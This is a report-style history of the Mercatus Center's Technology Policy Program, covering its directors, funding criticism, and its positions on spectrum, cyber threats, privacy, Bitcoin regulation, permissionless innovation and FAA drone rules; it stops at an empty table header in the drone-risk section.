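# The Mercatus Center's Technology Policy Program from Jerry Brito to Adam Thierer

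## Who ran the program, and when

The Technology Policy Program was a group of scholars at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University in Virginia. It opened in September 2009, and its name was still in use in May 2018. Its members studied the regulation of technology and wrote about the internet, radio spectrum, privacy, Bitcoin, drones, driverless cars and artificial intelligence. Much of that work is based on what they called permissionless innovation, the idea that governments should allow new technologies and business models by default and restrict them only when someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. The program's known directors were Jerry Brito, Eli Dourado and Christopher Koopman. Its leading author, Adam Thierer, was a senior research fellow.

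Mercatus is based at George Mason University, a public university, but private donors fund its work. The university's provost appoints the center's faculty director, a post the economist Tyler Cowen held when Thierer described the arrangement in *Thierer Joining Mercatus Center’s Technology Policy Program* (2010). Daniel Rothschild was executive director for ten years. George Mason University's *Benjamin Klutsey is the Mercatus Center’s next executive director* (2024) gives 1 June 2024 as the date of the handover to Klutsey. He spoke of advancing "the classical liberal tradition", which favours free markets and limited government.

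The program's scholars wrote research papers, short policy briefs, journal articles and books, and testified before Congress. They also filed public interest comments. A US agency planning a new rule usually publishes its proposal and invites anyone to respond, and a public interest comment is a scholar's response. In February 2013, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, asked the public how it should handle privacy at six planned test sites for drones. Brito, Dourado and Thierer answered on the program's behalf in *Unmanned Aircraft System Test Site Program*.

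Brito also hosted a weekly podcast, Surprisingly Free, in which he interviewed an author, academic or entrepreneur for about half an hour. The Mercatus Center's biographical page *Jerry Brito* credits him with building OpenRegs.com, which made the federal government's files of proposed rules easier to access. It also credits him and Dourado with building WCITLeaks.org, a transparency site about the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

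### The directors

| Director | Took over | Left | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Brito | 28 September 2009 | 18 August 2014 | Executive director, Coin Center |
| Eli Dourado | Between August 2014 and March 2016 | April 2017 | Head of global policy and communications, Boom |
| Christopher Koopman | After Dourado left | By 18 May 2018 | Senior director, Center for Growth and Opportunity |

Brito's starting date is the firmest of the three, because he announced it himself. On 28 September 2009 he wrote on Technology Liberation Front, a group blog about technology policy, that Mercatus was launching the program that day and that he would direct it. The post, *New blog and podcast* (2009), gave at least as much room to the podcast, which he had modelled on EconTalk, an economics interview show. His first guest was the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, who talked about bottom-up processes,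 innovation and the future of news. In *A Surprisingly Free Conversation*, Lee called the episode the program's "low-key launch".

Brito left Mercatus on 18 August 2014, telling colleagues and contacts by email only that he was moving to another venture. A month later he launched Coin Center, a Washington group that does research and advocacy on digital currencies such as Bitcoin, a subject he had already written about at Mercatus. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Think Tank Coin Center Launches with Star-Studded Support* put its first budget at $1 million. The money came from the industry and its investors, among them the payment company BitPay, the exchange Coinbase and the wallet company Xapo. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik joined the board. (CoinDesk also described Brito as a former executive director of Mercatus, which is a slip: he had directed the program,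 not the center.)

Brito ran Coin Center for ten years. In October 2024, when Axios published *Exit interview with Coin Center chief*, he was preparing to hand over to a long-time deputy at the end of the year. He told Axios that the group's successes included defeating a Trump administration attempt to regulate software wallets, which people use to hold their own cryptocurrency. He regretted not making a case for cryptocurrency to progressive lawmakers sooner, before many Democrats turned against it. It is not clear where he works in 2026.

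Eli Dourado, an economist with a doctorate from George Mason, came next. He had already worked at Mercatus under Brito and had advised the State Department on international telecommunications. It is uncertain when he became director, but he held the title by 10 March 2016, when he testified on commercial drones to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship. His written statement was Dourado (2016), *Creating an Environment of Permissionless Innovation for Unmanned Aircraft*. The program may have had another director, or none, for up to nineteen months after Brito left. SXSW's *Eli Dourado*, a speaker biography for the 2017 edition of the technology and music festival in Austin, Texas, still lists him as director.

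In his farewell, *A new adventure*, Dourado marked the end of five years at Mercatus and announced that he would start in mid-April at Boom, a company that wants to build a supersonic airliner. Part of his new job was to persuade policymakers to lift the American speed limit on flight over land, which rules out supersonic trips from coast to coast. He had taken up that cause at Mercatus the year before. By December 2018 he headed Boom's Washington office, according to *Eli Dourado*, a speaker's page at ITIF, a technology think tank in the city. He later returned to research as a senior fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Eli Dourado*. His post in 2026 is likewise unclear.

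Christopher Koopman had the shortest tenure of the three. A lawyer by training, he wrote about taxi regulation, home sharing, flight sharing and certificate-of-need laws, which require hospitals to get a state's permission before expanding. The Mercatus Center's biographical page *Christopher Koopman* confirms that he directed the program. Neither that page nor the announcement that he had joined the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah as senior director of strategy and research gives dates, so they have to come from his public appearances. He was due to speak in Washington on 18 May 2018 as a member of the Utah center's staff, and four days later he testified to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in the same capacity, according to the center's *Koopman Testifies Before Joint Economic Committee* (2018). If he took over when Dourado left, he directed the program for at most thirteen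 months.

Koopman kept a tie to Mercatus as a senior affiliated scholar and rose to executive director in Utah. He has since become chief executive of the Abundance Institute, according to *Christopher Koopman*, an undated Center for Growth and Opportunity biography that is the latest source on his employment.

### After 2018

Koopman's successor is not established, but the program continued for at least a while after he left. The Regulatory Transparency Project's notice for a Washington event on 18 May 2018, *Emerging Technology in Transportation* (2018), listed Brent Skorup as "in the Technology Policy Program" at Mercatus and put him on the same panel as Koopman. Skorup, a lawyer, had come from the Information Economy Project at George Mason's law school. The Mercatus Center's announcement of his appointment as a research fellow listed his subjects as technology, telecommunications, radio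 spectrum and media markets. He wanted Congress to set up a commission to decide how much spectrum federal agencies need and to auction what they could spare.

After that the program's name is hard to find, though Mercatus kept publishing on technology. By about the spring of 2024 it was gathering this work under a topic heading. The Mercatus Center's *Technology and Innovation* stated the old principle that governments should generally permit experiments with new technology by default, but mentioned no program or director. Eleven of the twenty latest items there had "AI" in their titles. In November 2022 Mercatus had a Program on Innovation and Governance, whose director, Brian Knight, signed a regulatory comment on proxy voting, Griffin, Knight and Vollmer (2022). There is no firm evidence that this was the Technology Policy Program renamed, and proxy voting, the way investment funds vote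 the shares they hold, falls under securities law rather than technology.

The Mercatus Center's newsletter piece *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026) lists artificial intelligence as one of five priorities, alongside housing, public debt, labor markets and a scheme for young scholars. It names one researcher in the field, Ryan Hauser, and again does not mention a Technology Policy Program. So the subject and the outlook have survived at Mercatus, but it is unknown whether or when anyone formally closed or renamed the program.

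### Adam Thierer

Thierer stayed for twelve years while the program's directors changed, and his writing is the main source on what the program stood for. He joined because the Progress and Freedom Foundation, where he had been president, had closed. The foundation was a Washington think tank, founded in 1993, that worked on digital policy. The trade journalist John Eggerton reported that it closed at the end of September 2010 for lack of money (*Thierer Joins George Mason Mercatus Center*). Thierer started at Mercatus on 15 November. There he rejoined Brito, a former colleague at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and he credited Brito with developing the program.

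His announcement that day also explained his purpose. Thierer complained that scholars who reject market-based solutions dominated the university centers for internet law. He thought they knew little about Austrian economics, which stresses that economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it. He thought they also knew little about public choice, which treats officials and politicians as people who pursue their own interests like everyone else. He wrote that nearly all the signs pointed to digital technology improving human life, and he objected that many academics and activists told a defeatist story about it. He hoped to help build a university program to argue the opposite.

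The Mercatus Center's biographical page *Adam Thierer* lists him as a senior research fellow from 2010 to 2022, not as a director. It lists books, including *Permissionless Innovation* and *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, and papers on virtual reality, 3D printing and artificial intelligence. It also includes public interest comments on small drones, the sharing economy, automated vehicles and connected household devices, and a radio appearance about home delivery of liquor. In 2022 he moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank in Washington, where he still works in 2026. The R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* lists him as a resident senior fellow on its technology and innovation team. He is also a visiting senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group.

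### Money and independence

Critics of Mercatus usually point to its ties to the family of Charles Koch, the industrialist who has financed much of the American free-market movement. The best-known version of this criticism is Jane Mayer's 2010 New Yorker article "Covert Operations", which reported that the Koch family's foundations had given George Mason University more than $30 million, much of it for Mercatus. It quoted critics who saw the center as a respectable academic front for its donors' business interests. Their complaint was mainly about environmental rules, where Koch's companies had an obvious stake, and it applies only loosely to drones or online privacy. Gifts from technology companies would matter more, but US law does not require this kind of nonprofit to publish its donors' names, and this report does not establish whether such companies gave to Mercatus or how much.

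*Federal Aviation Administration Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014), a Mercatus Center filing, describes the program as "dedicated to advancing knowledge of the impact of regulation on society". The program said in its filings that its comments did not represent the views of any affected party. This disclaimer did not address who stood to gain if an agency took the program's advice, a question made awkward by the directors' next jobs. Shortly before Brito left, Mercatus published a critique he had co-written of the BitLicense, New York's proposed license for virtual currency businesses. The following month he was running a group funded by virtual currency businesses. Dourado argued for supersonic flight at Mercatus and then went to work for a company whose business depended on it. Koopman went to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which the Charles Koch Foundation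 and the Huntsman Foundation set up with a joint gift in 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups and their funders.

None of this is evidence that a donor or a future employer bought a conclusion. Thierer had covered many of the same issues for years before Mercatus hired him, and a company looking for an advocate will naturally pick someone who already agrees with it. But the program's recommendations did overlap with what particular industries wanted, which is a good reason to judge its arguments by how they fared in each field rather than by its assurance that it was independent.

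## Internet, spectrum, privacy and Bitcoin

### Who should control the airwaves

Brito wrote his main article on radio spectrum as a legal fellow at Mercatus, before the program existed and three years before he became director. For most of the twentieth century, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, decided what each band of frequencies was for and who could have a license to use it. The holder of a television license could not sell it to a phone company, even for far more than the holder could earn by using the frequencies for television. Defenders of this system usually argued that spectrum is scarce. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase replied that nearly everything is scarce, and that elsewhere prices determine who gets it. He wanted the government to sell rights to frequencies and let a market in them develop.

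Around the turn of the century, several legal scholars, including Yochai Benkler, Lawrence Lessig and Kevin Werbach, proposed that spectrum could be a commons, open to anyone with suitable equipment. They presented this as a third way between government control and private ownership. Early receivers could not separate two strong signals on nearby frequencies, so each station needed a channel to itself. Newer radios contain computers that let them spread a weak signal across a wide band and recover it at the other end, or check for other users before transmitting. If radios can avoid interfering with each other, these scholars argued, nobody needs an exclusive right to a frequency.

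Brito (2006), in *The Spectrum Commons in Theory and Practice*, replied that there is no third way. His argument depends on the difference between a commons and open access. Under open access anyone can use a resource without limit, which works for sunshine but ruins anything scarce. A commons has rules about who may use it, when and how. Medieval English villagers who shared a pasture, for example, limited the number of animals each could graze. Highways and Central Park, to which advocates compared open spectrum, have rules too. Drivers have to obey traffic laws, and anyone who wants one of the park's baseball fields needs a permit from the city. So someone has to set the rules for a shared band, and in the advocates' proposals that would be the government.

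Brito thought the old problems would then return. Without prices, the FCC cannot know what it gives up when it chooses one rule over another. A low limit on transmitting power, for example, protects short-range devices but excludes longer-range uses. Companies also lobby for rules that suit their products. Cisco, Apple and other Wi-Fi backers fought a rule change that would have helped a rival standard, HomeRF. The government may also fail to enforce its rules. Citizens band radio was a very popular shared band until users fitted illegal amplifiers and drowned each other out, and the FCC did little to stop them.

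His test case was the 3650–3700 MHz band, which the FCC was then opening. A March 2005 order provided for an unlimited number of licenses, with no priority for earlier arrivals. Devices had to use some method of taking turns, but the FCC left the details to industry. Licensees also had to "make every effort" to avoid interfering with each other. Brito argued that if the FCC took those words literally, a newcomer might have to spend ruinous sums protecting everyone already there, and if it took them loosely, users would have no reason to hold back. He found it hard to imagine much private investment on those terms.

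The *Stanford Technology Law Review* published the final version in February 2007, and a colleague praised it in Technology Liberation Front's *Brito Deconstructs Spectrum Commons Theory* (2007) for debunking the commons school. Another writer there accepted the main point in Technology Liberation Front's *A Belated Critique of Jerry's Commons Paper* (2008) but thought Brito had idealized the alternative, private ownership of spectrum. He argued that radio waves cross property lines and leak into neighboring frequencies, so even a pure system of ownership needs official limits on how much leakage counts as trespass, and those limits give regulators the same opening to meddle. He also thought Wi-Fi was a real third way, with almost no regulation beyond simple technical limits, though it works only at low power.

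Benkler (2012) made a similar argument with much more evidence in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum*. He quoted three of Brito's section headings as a succinct summary of the opposing case: "Given a Commons, a Controller; Given a Controller, the Government; Given Government, Inefficiency." He replied that no advocate of a commons had proposed abolishing all rules, and that spectrum property depends on government decisions just as much as a commons does. For instance, when the FCC auctions frequencies in separated pairs of 5 MHz channels, it favors cellular networks over systems that need one wide band. He conceded that lobbying over shared bands was a problem, but saw it as a reason to design them carefully.

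He then looked at what companies had chosen. By his count, open wireless carried 80 percent of wireless healthcare, 70 percent of electric utilities' smart-grid communications, and between 40 and 70 percent of mobile broadband data. Licensed spectrum dominated only one of the seven markets he studied, vehicle fleet management. This is strong evidence that shared bands can be very useful, but it weakens Brito's argument less than it seems to. Brito had already explained that Wi-Fi works because most of it runs inside homes, cafés and campuses where one owner controls the space. Traffic share also doesn't measure value, since a phone call from a moving car may be worth more to the caller than a film streamed at home.

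Benkler also returned to Brito's test case, the 3650 MHz band. He thought it was too soon to call it a failure, but the signs were poor. Towerstream, which had planned to use the band for internet service in ten cities, had turned to Wi-Fi instead. Brito had expected weak investment because the band was a government commons. Benkler blamed the FCC for not making it enough of a commons, because it had required licenses and shaped the rules around rural internet providers, which left manufacturers with a small market. One band is too little evidence to tell which of them was right. In 2015 the FCC made the band part of a wider shared band, where private companies run databases that tell radios which channels they may use. The band still has a controller, as Brito said it must, but much of the control is automated.

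Brent Skorup later studied the federal government's own spectrum for the program. In *Reclaiming Federal Spectrum*, Skorup (2013) wrote that federal agencies had sole use of 14 percent of the frequencies below 3.1 GHz, shared another 54 percent, and paid virtually nothing for any of it, so they had little reason to use it well or give it up. He wanted Congress to set up a commission with the power to move agencies' systems to free up spectrum. In the longer run, he proposed that a single agency hold all federal spectrum and lease it out at roughly market rates, as the General Services Administration does with federal office space.

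The main rival plan came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which in 2012 had called for civilians to share federal bands extensively without moving the agencies. Skorup was wary of sharing that depends on radios finding gaps in real time. In *Sweeten the Deal*, Skorup (2016) recommended overlay licenses. A company buys the rights to a band that an agency still occupies and works around the agency's equipment, and it can also pay the agency to leave. His reason, given in *Developing a Sustainable Spectrum Strategy for America's Future*, a comment to the Commerce Department, was that few easy transfers of federal spectrum were left. The weakness of overlay licenses is that agencies do not respond to money as companies do. Officials cannot keep the proceeds for themselves, and the military may not want to sell a radar band at any price.

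The broader case for Coase's approach has held up well. Hazlett, Palida and Weiss (2023), in *Governing complex externalities*, found that wireless markets became far more crowded after the move toward flexible, tradable licenses. Much else changed in those years, most notably the spread of smartphones, but interference did not stop the markets from growing.

### Cyber threats and a UN treaty

Brito's next large target was the fear of cyberattack. In 2010 Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that cyberattacks could be devastating, and many others in Washington said much the same. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Brito and his Mercatus colleague Tate Watkins called this threat inflation. They pointed out that the public had seen little evidence for the worst scenarios, while defense contractors and others stood to gain from the spending. In the 2012 journal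 version, they compared the warnings to official claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and to the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers. They did not deny that attacks happened, but they wanted officials to drop the apocalyptic language, declassify their evidence and stop treating crime, espionage and war as one danger.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a direct reply, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, whose author welcomed the debate but thought the paper's conclusions were wrong. Later events partly supported both sides. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost them billions of dollars. The damage was serious but fell well short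 of the mass casualties in the most alarming forecasts. In hindsight, the demand for evidence looks sound, but the suspicion that money explained much of the alarm looks weaker.

In 2012 Brito and Dourado launched WCITLeaks.org to publish proposals made to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's member states were to meet in Dubai that December, at the World Conference on International Telecommunications, to revise a 1988 treaty that mostly concerned telephone service. US officials said that Russia, China and others wanted to extend it to the internet, but the public could not check because the ITU kept the proposals on a password-protected site. In June Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, urged the US government to release a document that compiled all of them. His post reminded Brito of his own earlier offer on Twitter to host such papers. Brito opened *Today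 we're launching WCITLeaks.org* (Technology Liberation Front, 2012) by saying that the popular claim that the UN was trying to take over the internet was "not really true." He explained that he and Dourado had built the site in a couple of hours, and that anyone with a document could submit it anonymously for them to publish.

The site published preparatory reports and governments' proposed changes to the treaty. Dourado later wrote on Technology Liberation Front (2013) that there had been dozens of documents and that some had helped delegates who lacked copies. He and Brito also added policy analysis from civil society groups, and in *The new WCITLeaks* Dourado mocked the ITU for complaining of misinformation about papers it kept secret. The ITU then agreed to publish the main draft and take comments on it online, according to Next TV's *ITU to Release Telecom Draft; Some Critics Underwhelmed*.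 It is hard to say how much WCITLeaks contributed to this decision, since several civil society groups had also demanded the documents. Intellectual Property Watch's *All WCIT Documents Published For First Time* (2012) reports that the complete set came from .nxt, a private information service on internet policy, which released it in late November.

Dourado went to Dubai as a member of the US delegation. During the conference another proposal leaked, from the United Arab Emirates with support from Russia, China and others. The Hindu described it as a plan to put the web under government control, with broad powers of surveillance. The proposal was left out of the treaty. According to the ITU, 89 of the 151 countries present signed the final text on 14 December. The new articles committed governments to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and to limit unsolicited bulk messages. Another clause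 excluded content from the treaty's scope. The United States and 54 other countries did not sign that day. Many of them objected to a separate, nonbinding resolution that encouraged governments to keep discussing the internet at the ITU. The treaty took effect in January 2015 for the countries that had accepted it.

Mueller, whose post had prompted WCITLeaks, made the sharpest criticism of the refusal. In the Internet Governance Project's *ITU-Phobia* (2012), he noted that the revised treaty did not contain the word "internet" and that the Americans had kept out nearly everything they opposed, then treated the result as a defeat. He thought they had wildly overestimated the ITU, a declining body with no power to enforce its rules and no control over internet standards or addresses. The people he blamed included Vint Cerf of Google, whose warning Brito had quoted when he launched WCITLeaks.

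In effect, Mueller was accusing the treaty's opponents of threat inflation, which Brito and Watkins had criticized in others a year earlier. The charge fits some of the American campaign better than it fits Brito, who had rejected the takeover story in his first paragraph. The leaked proposal shows that some governments did want much more control, but they did not get it. The case for making the documents public did not depend on the ITU being dangerous.

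Brito saw excessive copyright as another way for government to restrict what people do online. He edited *Copyright Unbalanced* (2012), a Mercatus book in which libertarian and conservative writers argued that Congress had extended copyright far beyond what authors need as an incentive to create. This position put the program at odds with the film and music industries, so its opposition to regulation did not always favor established businesses.

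### Privacy and connected devices

Thierer applied the idea of threat inflation to information technology in general, as he explained in Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012). The resulting article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, appeared in a Minnesota law journal in 2013. He used "technopanic" to mean intense public or political alarm that goes beyond the evidence that a new technology is harmful. One of his examples was the fear in the mid-2000s that sexual predators were hunting children on MySpace, then the leading social network. In 2006 the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a bill requiring schools and libraries that took certain federal funds to restrict access to such sites, but it never became law.

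He traced these alarms to nostalgia, the market for bad news and interest groups that profit from fear, among other causes. He then ranked responses from most to least restrictive: prohibition, regulation in advance, building resilience, and adapting. Thierer wanted policymakers to start with the last two, because people usually learn to live with a new technology and a ban prevents them from learning. The history supports him on comic books and MySpace, but it is a poor guide to any new case because a list of past panics leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right.

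In 2014 and 2015, Thierer extended the argument to fitness bands, smart thermostats and other connected devices in *The Internet of Things and Wearable Technology*. Privacy law often builds on the Fair Information Practice Principles, a standard list of duties such as notice, individual control and security. Thierer argued that strict versions of these principles would suit connected devices poorly, because a wristband has no room for a privacy notice and companies often discover valuable uses for data only after collecting it. He preferred to teach people about the risks, give them tools to protect themselves and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursue companies that deceived or harmed them. The FTC had already pursued TRENDnet, a maker of home security cameras, in 2013 after hackers put live video from hundreds of its customers' cameras online.

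The law professor Scott Peppet saw the same difficulty but favored regulation. In *Regulating the Internet of Things* (2014), he examined twenty popular devices and found no privacy information in the box with any of them, so buyers could not protect themselves from practices they had no way to learn about. He also warned that sensor data is very hard to make anonymous, and that insurers, employers and lenders could draw conclusions from it that the wearer never expected. He wanted legal limits on such uses. In January 2015, FTC staff said a law specifically for connected devices would be premature, but they asked companies to collect less data and repeated the agency's call for a general privacy law.

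Security turned out to be the weakest part of Thierer's case. In October 2016 attackers used the Mirai malware to take over large numbers of cameras and routers, many still using their factory passwords, and made major websites unreachable for much of a day. The cameras' owners barely noticed, and education and user tools do little when the harm falls on strangers, because the buyer has no reason to pay for a safer device. California passed a basic security law for connected devices in 2018, and Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords since 2024. Both are the kind of general rule Thierer had hoped to avoid, but neither burdens manufacturers heavily.

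### Bitcoin

Brito and Andrea Castillo wrote *Bitcoin: A Primer for Policymakers* (2013) for officials who had barely heard of the currency. Digital files are easy to copy, so earlier forms of online money needed a company to prevent double spending, or using the same dollar twice. Bitcoin replaces the company with a public ledger that a network of computers maintains. Brito and Castillo saw promise in cheap payments and remittances. They admitted that prices were volatile, that thieves had robbed exchanges and that criminals used bitcoins, but pointed out that criminals use cash too. They wanted regulators to clarify how existing law applied and to avoid rules that would stifle the technology.

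New York's Department of Financial Services proposed the BitLicense in July 2014. Supporters could point to Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, which had collapsed that February after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins. In August, Brito and Dourado filed the program's comment, which objected that New York would impose stricter requirements on a company because it used Bitcoin. They did not dispute that a state could license businesses that hold other people's money, as states already license money transmitters such as Western Union.

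The final rule of June 2015 partly addressed such criticism. New York stated that writing and distributing software did not by itself require a license, cut the record-keeping period from ten years to seven, and created a conditional license for young companies. But it kept separate rules for virtual currency on capital, cybersecurity and the approval of new products. Several exchanges, including Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New Yorkers that summer because they would not accept the terms.

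The BitLicense kept some honest companies out of New York, and for some years their departures seemed to prove the program right about the harm the license would do. But it also kept out at least one disastrous company. The exchange FTX, which failed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars, had no BitLicense, and its American platform had not been open to New Yorkers. In 2014 neither the program nor the state could have known whether the license would cause more harm than it prevented.

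## Permissionless innovation, drones and other vehicles

### The argument

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) turned the program's approach into a general principle. He presented technology policy as a choice between two attitudes. Under permissionless innovation, restricting an innovation requires a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. Under the precautionary principle, as he defined it, governments restrict or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will not harm any person, group, law, norm or tradition.

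The phrase "permissionless innovation" is older than Thierer's book of that name. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, used it in The New York Times in May 2012, when he credited permissionless innovation with the internet's economic benefits. Thierer wrote on Technology Liberation Front in 2017 that he had never found out who coined it. Some people credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy admiral who said it was easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission, but she doesn't seem to have used the phrase itself.

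Thierer's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee the most valuable uses of a new technology.
2. Early rules therefore block benefits that nobody can list.
3. Courts, existing law and social norms can deal with real harms as they appear.
4. People adapt to new technologies.
5. So anyone who wants a restriction should have to prove the harm first.

The internet is Thierer's main evidence that nobody can foresee the best uses of a new technology. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that it was antisocial and illegal to send commercial e-mail over ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew. When the government dropped its restrictions on commercial use around 1990, no official could have foreseen search engines, social networks or ransomware. Because harms are as hard to foresee as benefits, unpredictability alone can't settle whether innovators should need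 permission. Thierer's argument also depends on the claim that the benefits of new technology almost always outweigh the harms. That is plausible as a summary of the last two centuries, but it is little help in judging a particular machine.

An enlarged edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) called for a rigorous benefit-cost analysis before any restriction. But nobody can put a number on blocked benefits that they cannot list, so an advocate can assume those benefits are as large as he likes. Early rules can also help an industry grow. Aviation companies lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licenses for pilots and aircraft, because they thought the business could not reach its potential without safety standards.

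Courts deal well with harm when the victims know who hurt them, can prove it and can collect damages. In his history of the internet, Thierer gives much of the credit for its growth to Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law may have been wise, but elsewhere he relies on lawsuits to remedy harm.

The program's favorite example of adaptation was the camera. In their April 2013 comment on drones, Brito and colleagues recalled that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had attacked "instantaneous photographs" in an 1890 article, "The Right to Privacy". People soon got used to cameras and developed manners for using them, but Americans also adapted by changing the law. Courts and legislatures built the modern right to sue for invasion of privacy largely on Warren and Brandeis's article, and the same comment relied on that right to protect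 people from drones.

The burden of proof depends on what counts as a "compelling case" and as "serious harm". In the 2016 edition Thierer tried to be more exact, writing that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a harm has to meet all five conditions, hardly any existing safety rule is justified, since few single accidents are either probable or catastrophic. He also put "psychic" harms among those that generally don't justify precaution, which excludes many privacy complaints regardless of the evidence. A year later he conceded on Technology Liberation Front that neither side had a widely shared definition of technological harm.

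In the same post he admitted that the precautionary principle is "not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest." Few people hold the version in his book. The best-known statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is much weaker: where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Most defenders of permissionless innovation, Thierer added, mean something like "don't rush to regulate." Someone who accepts the Rio wording could agree with that in most cases, but the two sides would still disagree about what to do when the evidence is thin and the possible harm is large, a question that drones soon raised.

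### Privacy at the drone test sites

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to set up six test sites and open American airspace to commercial drones by September 2015. The FAA proposed that each site publish a privacy policy, take public comments on it and apply it to every flight. The policy "should be informed by" the Fair Information Practice Principles.

Brito and colleagues asked the FAA to strike this requirement. They described airspace as a platform like the internet, whose best uses would appear only after the government lifted its restrictions, and urged the agency to restrict commercial drones only if there was clear evidence of actual harm. They gave four reasons why the FAA should not regulate privacy. They argued that it had no authority to do so, since the drone provisions of the 2012 law mentioned safety more than twenty times but never mentioned privacy. No privacy violation had yet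 occurred that justified the rule. Laws on trespass and peeping Toms, and lawsuits for invasion of privacy, already protected people. Industry codes and public pressure also needed time to work. Dourado added on Technology Liberation Front that nobody would have known how to regulate online privacy before the internet opened to business, because nobody had yet seen how online commerce worked.

Their main example was a real estate agent whose drone photographs a house for sale and captures some passers-by. Under a strict reading of the principles, the agent would have to warn everyone in the street first, let them opt out, show them even the unused photographs, and pay for security to protect images taken in a public place. This is a good argument against applying the full list to every drone with a camera. The FAA had proposed much less. It wanted policies at six publicly run sites, and a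 site could have met the requirement with a sensible rule about blurring or deleting faces. The authors replied that the FAA would set a precedent for all commercial drones.

Privacy groups thought the same wording was too weak. In its *Comment on “Unmanned Aircraft System Test Site Program”* (2013), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for a binding minimum policy, independent audits, and a way for residents to opt their property out of the test area. It argued that the low cost of drones changes the nature of aerial surveillance. A sheriff's office in Colorado had estimated that drones could do 30 percent of the work of manned aircraft for 2 percent of the cost. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2013), which had earlier petitioned the FAA to address privacy, wanted mandatory standards and a public database of all drone operators.

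The digital rights group EFF, in its *Public Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation Regarding Proposed Privacy Requirements* (2013), suggested that test sites build fake houses to measure how much a drone could see. It also pointed out that drones can watch people without their knowledge, which is the best objection to the program's reliance on lawsuits, because people who don't know that a drone filmed them will not sue. None of the three groups asked the FAA to ground drones until someone proved them harmless.

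The FAA published its decision in the Federal Register (2013) that November. It agreed with the program that regulating privacy was not part of the FAA's mission, but held that it could attach suitable conditions to its contracts with the test sites. So it kept the proposed policies, which the program had wanted removed, and added three duties. Sites had to keep a record of every drone flown there, make each operator write a plan for using and retaining data, and publicly review their own compliance every year. The FAA refused nearly all the additions privacy groups wanted, including the audits, the binding minimum and the public database, partly because existing privacy laws and lawsuits might already deal with some of the problems.

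The FAA has since stayed out of drone privacy. EPIC sued because the 2016 drone rules did not cover privacy, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2018 because EPIC had not shown that the rules injured it or its members. The FAA now requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. The requirement is mainly for safety and law enforcement, but it also gives the public some of the flight information that the ACLU and EFF had sought. Real estate photography turned out to be as harmless as the program expected. But police drones have become common, and the program's comment, which dealt with commercial flights, barely addressed the surveillance that worried the ACLU most.

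### Would drones bring down airplanes?

In February 2015 the FAA proposed its first general rules for small commercial drones. Operators would have to keep the drone in sight, fly only in daylight, control one drone at a time and stay away from uninvolved people. The drone could not carry loads outside its body. In *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Dourado, Hagemann and Thierer welcomed the FAA's decision not to require a commercial pilot's license or an airworthiness certificate for each drone. They mainly objected that the agency had counted the risks of the activities it would forbid but ignored their benefits, although a presidential order required it to weigh both.

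Parcel delivery was their clearest example. A drone might drop a package on someone, but the van it replaces might run someone over, and there were 1.11 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles on American roads. The FAA should have made that comparison. The authors added that there were no reports of deaths from parcels dropped by drones, but this weakened their case because hardly any drones were delivering parcels. They also proposed that operators simply pay in court for the damage they cause, as drivers do.

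The FAA's final rules of June 2016 let drones carry external loads and make some paid deliveries within a state. They kept most other limits but let operators apply for waivers. The FAA had received thousands of comments, and there is no evidence that the program's in particular caused these changes.

Meanwhile the FAA had ordered owners of hobby drones weighing more than 250 grams to register, citing a rise in pilots' reports of drones. Drones had not yet hit any aircraft in American airspace, so Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?*, used bird strikes to assess the danger. The FAA had collected reports of strikes by birds and other wildlife since 1990. Of more than 160,000 strikes, only twelve had killed anyone. Only one of the twelve involved a commercial airline, and that plane had hit two deer on a runway.

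To estimate how often a drone would hit an aircraft, they took the 13,414 strikes by birds and flying mammals in 2014, divided them by roughly 10 billion birds and assumed that a bird spends half its life in the air. To estimate the damage, they used strikes by single animals from 2009 onward, when reporting was better, and modeled how the chance of damage or injury rises with the animal's weight. A strike by a 2-kilogram animal had about a 20 percent chance of damaging the aircraft and a 0.2 percent chance of injuring or killing someone. They multiplied the strike frequency by these chances to get the following results for a 2-kilogram drone.

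| Event | Expected number per 100,000 hours of drone flight | One event per |
|---|---|---|
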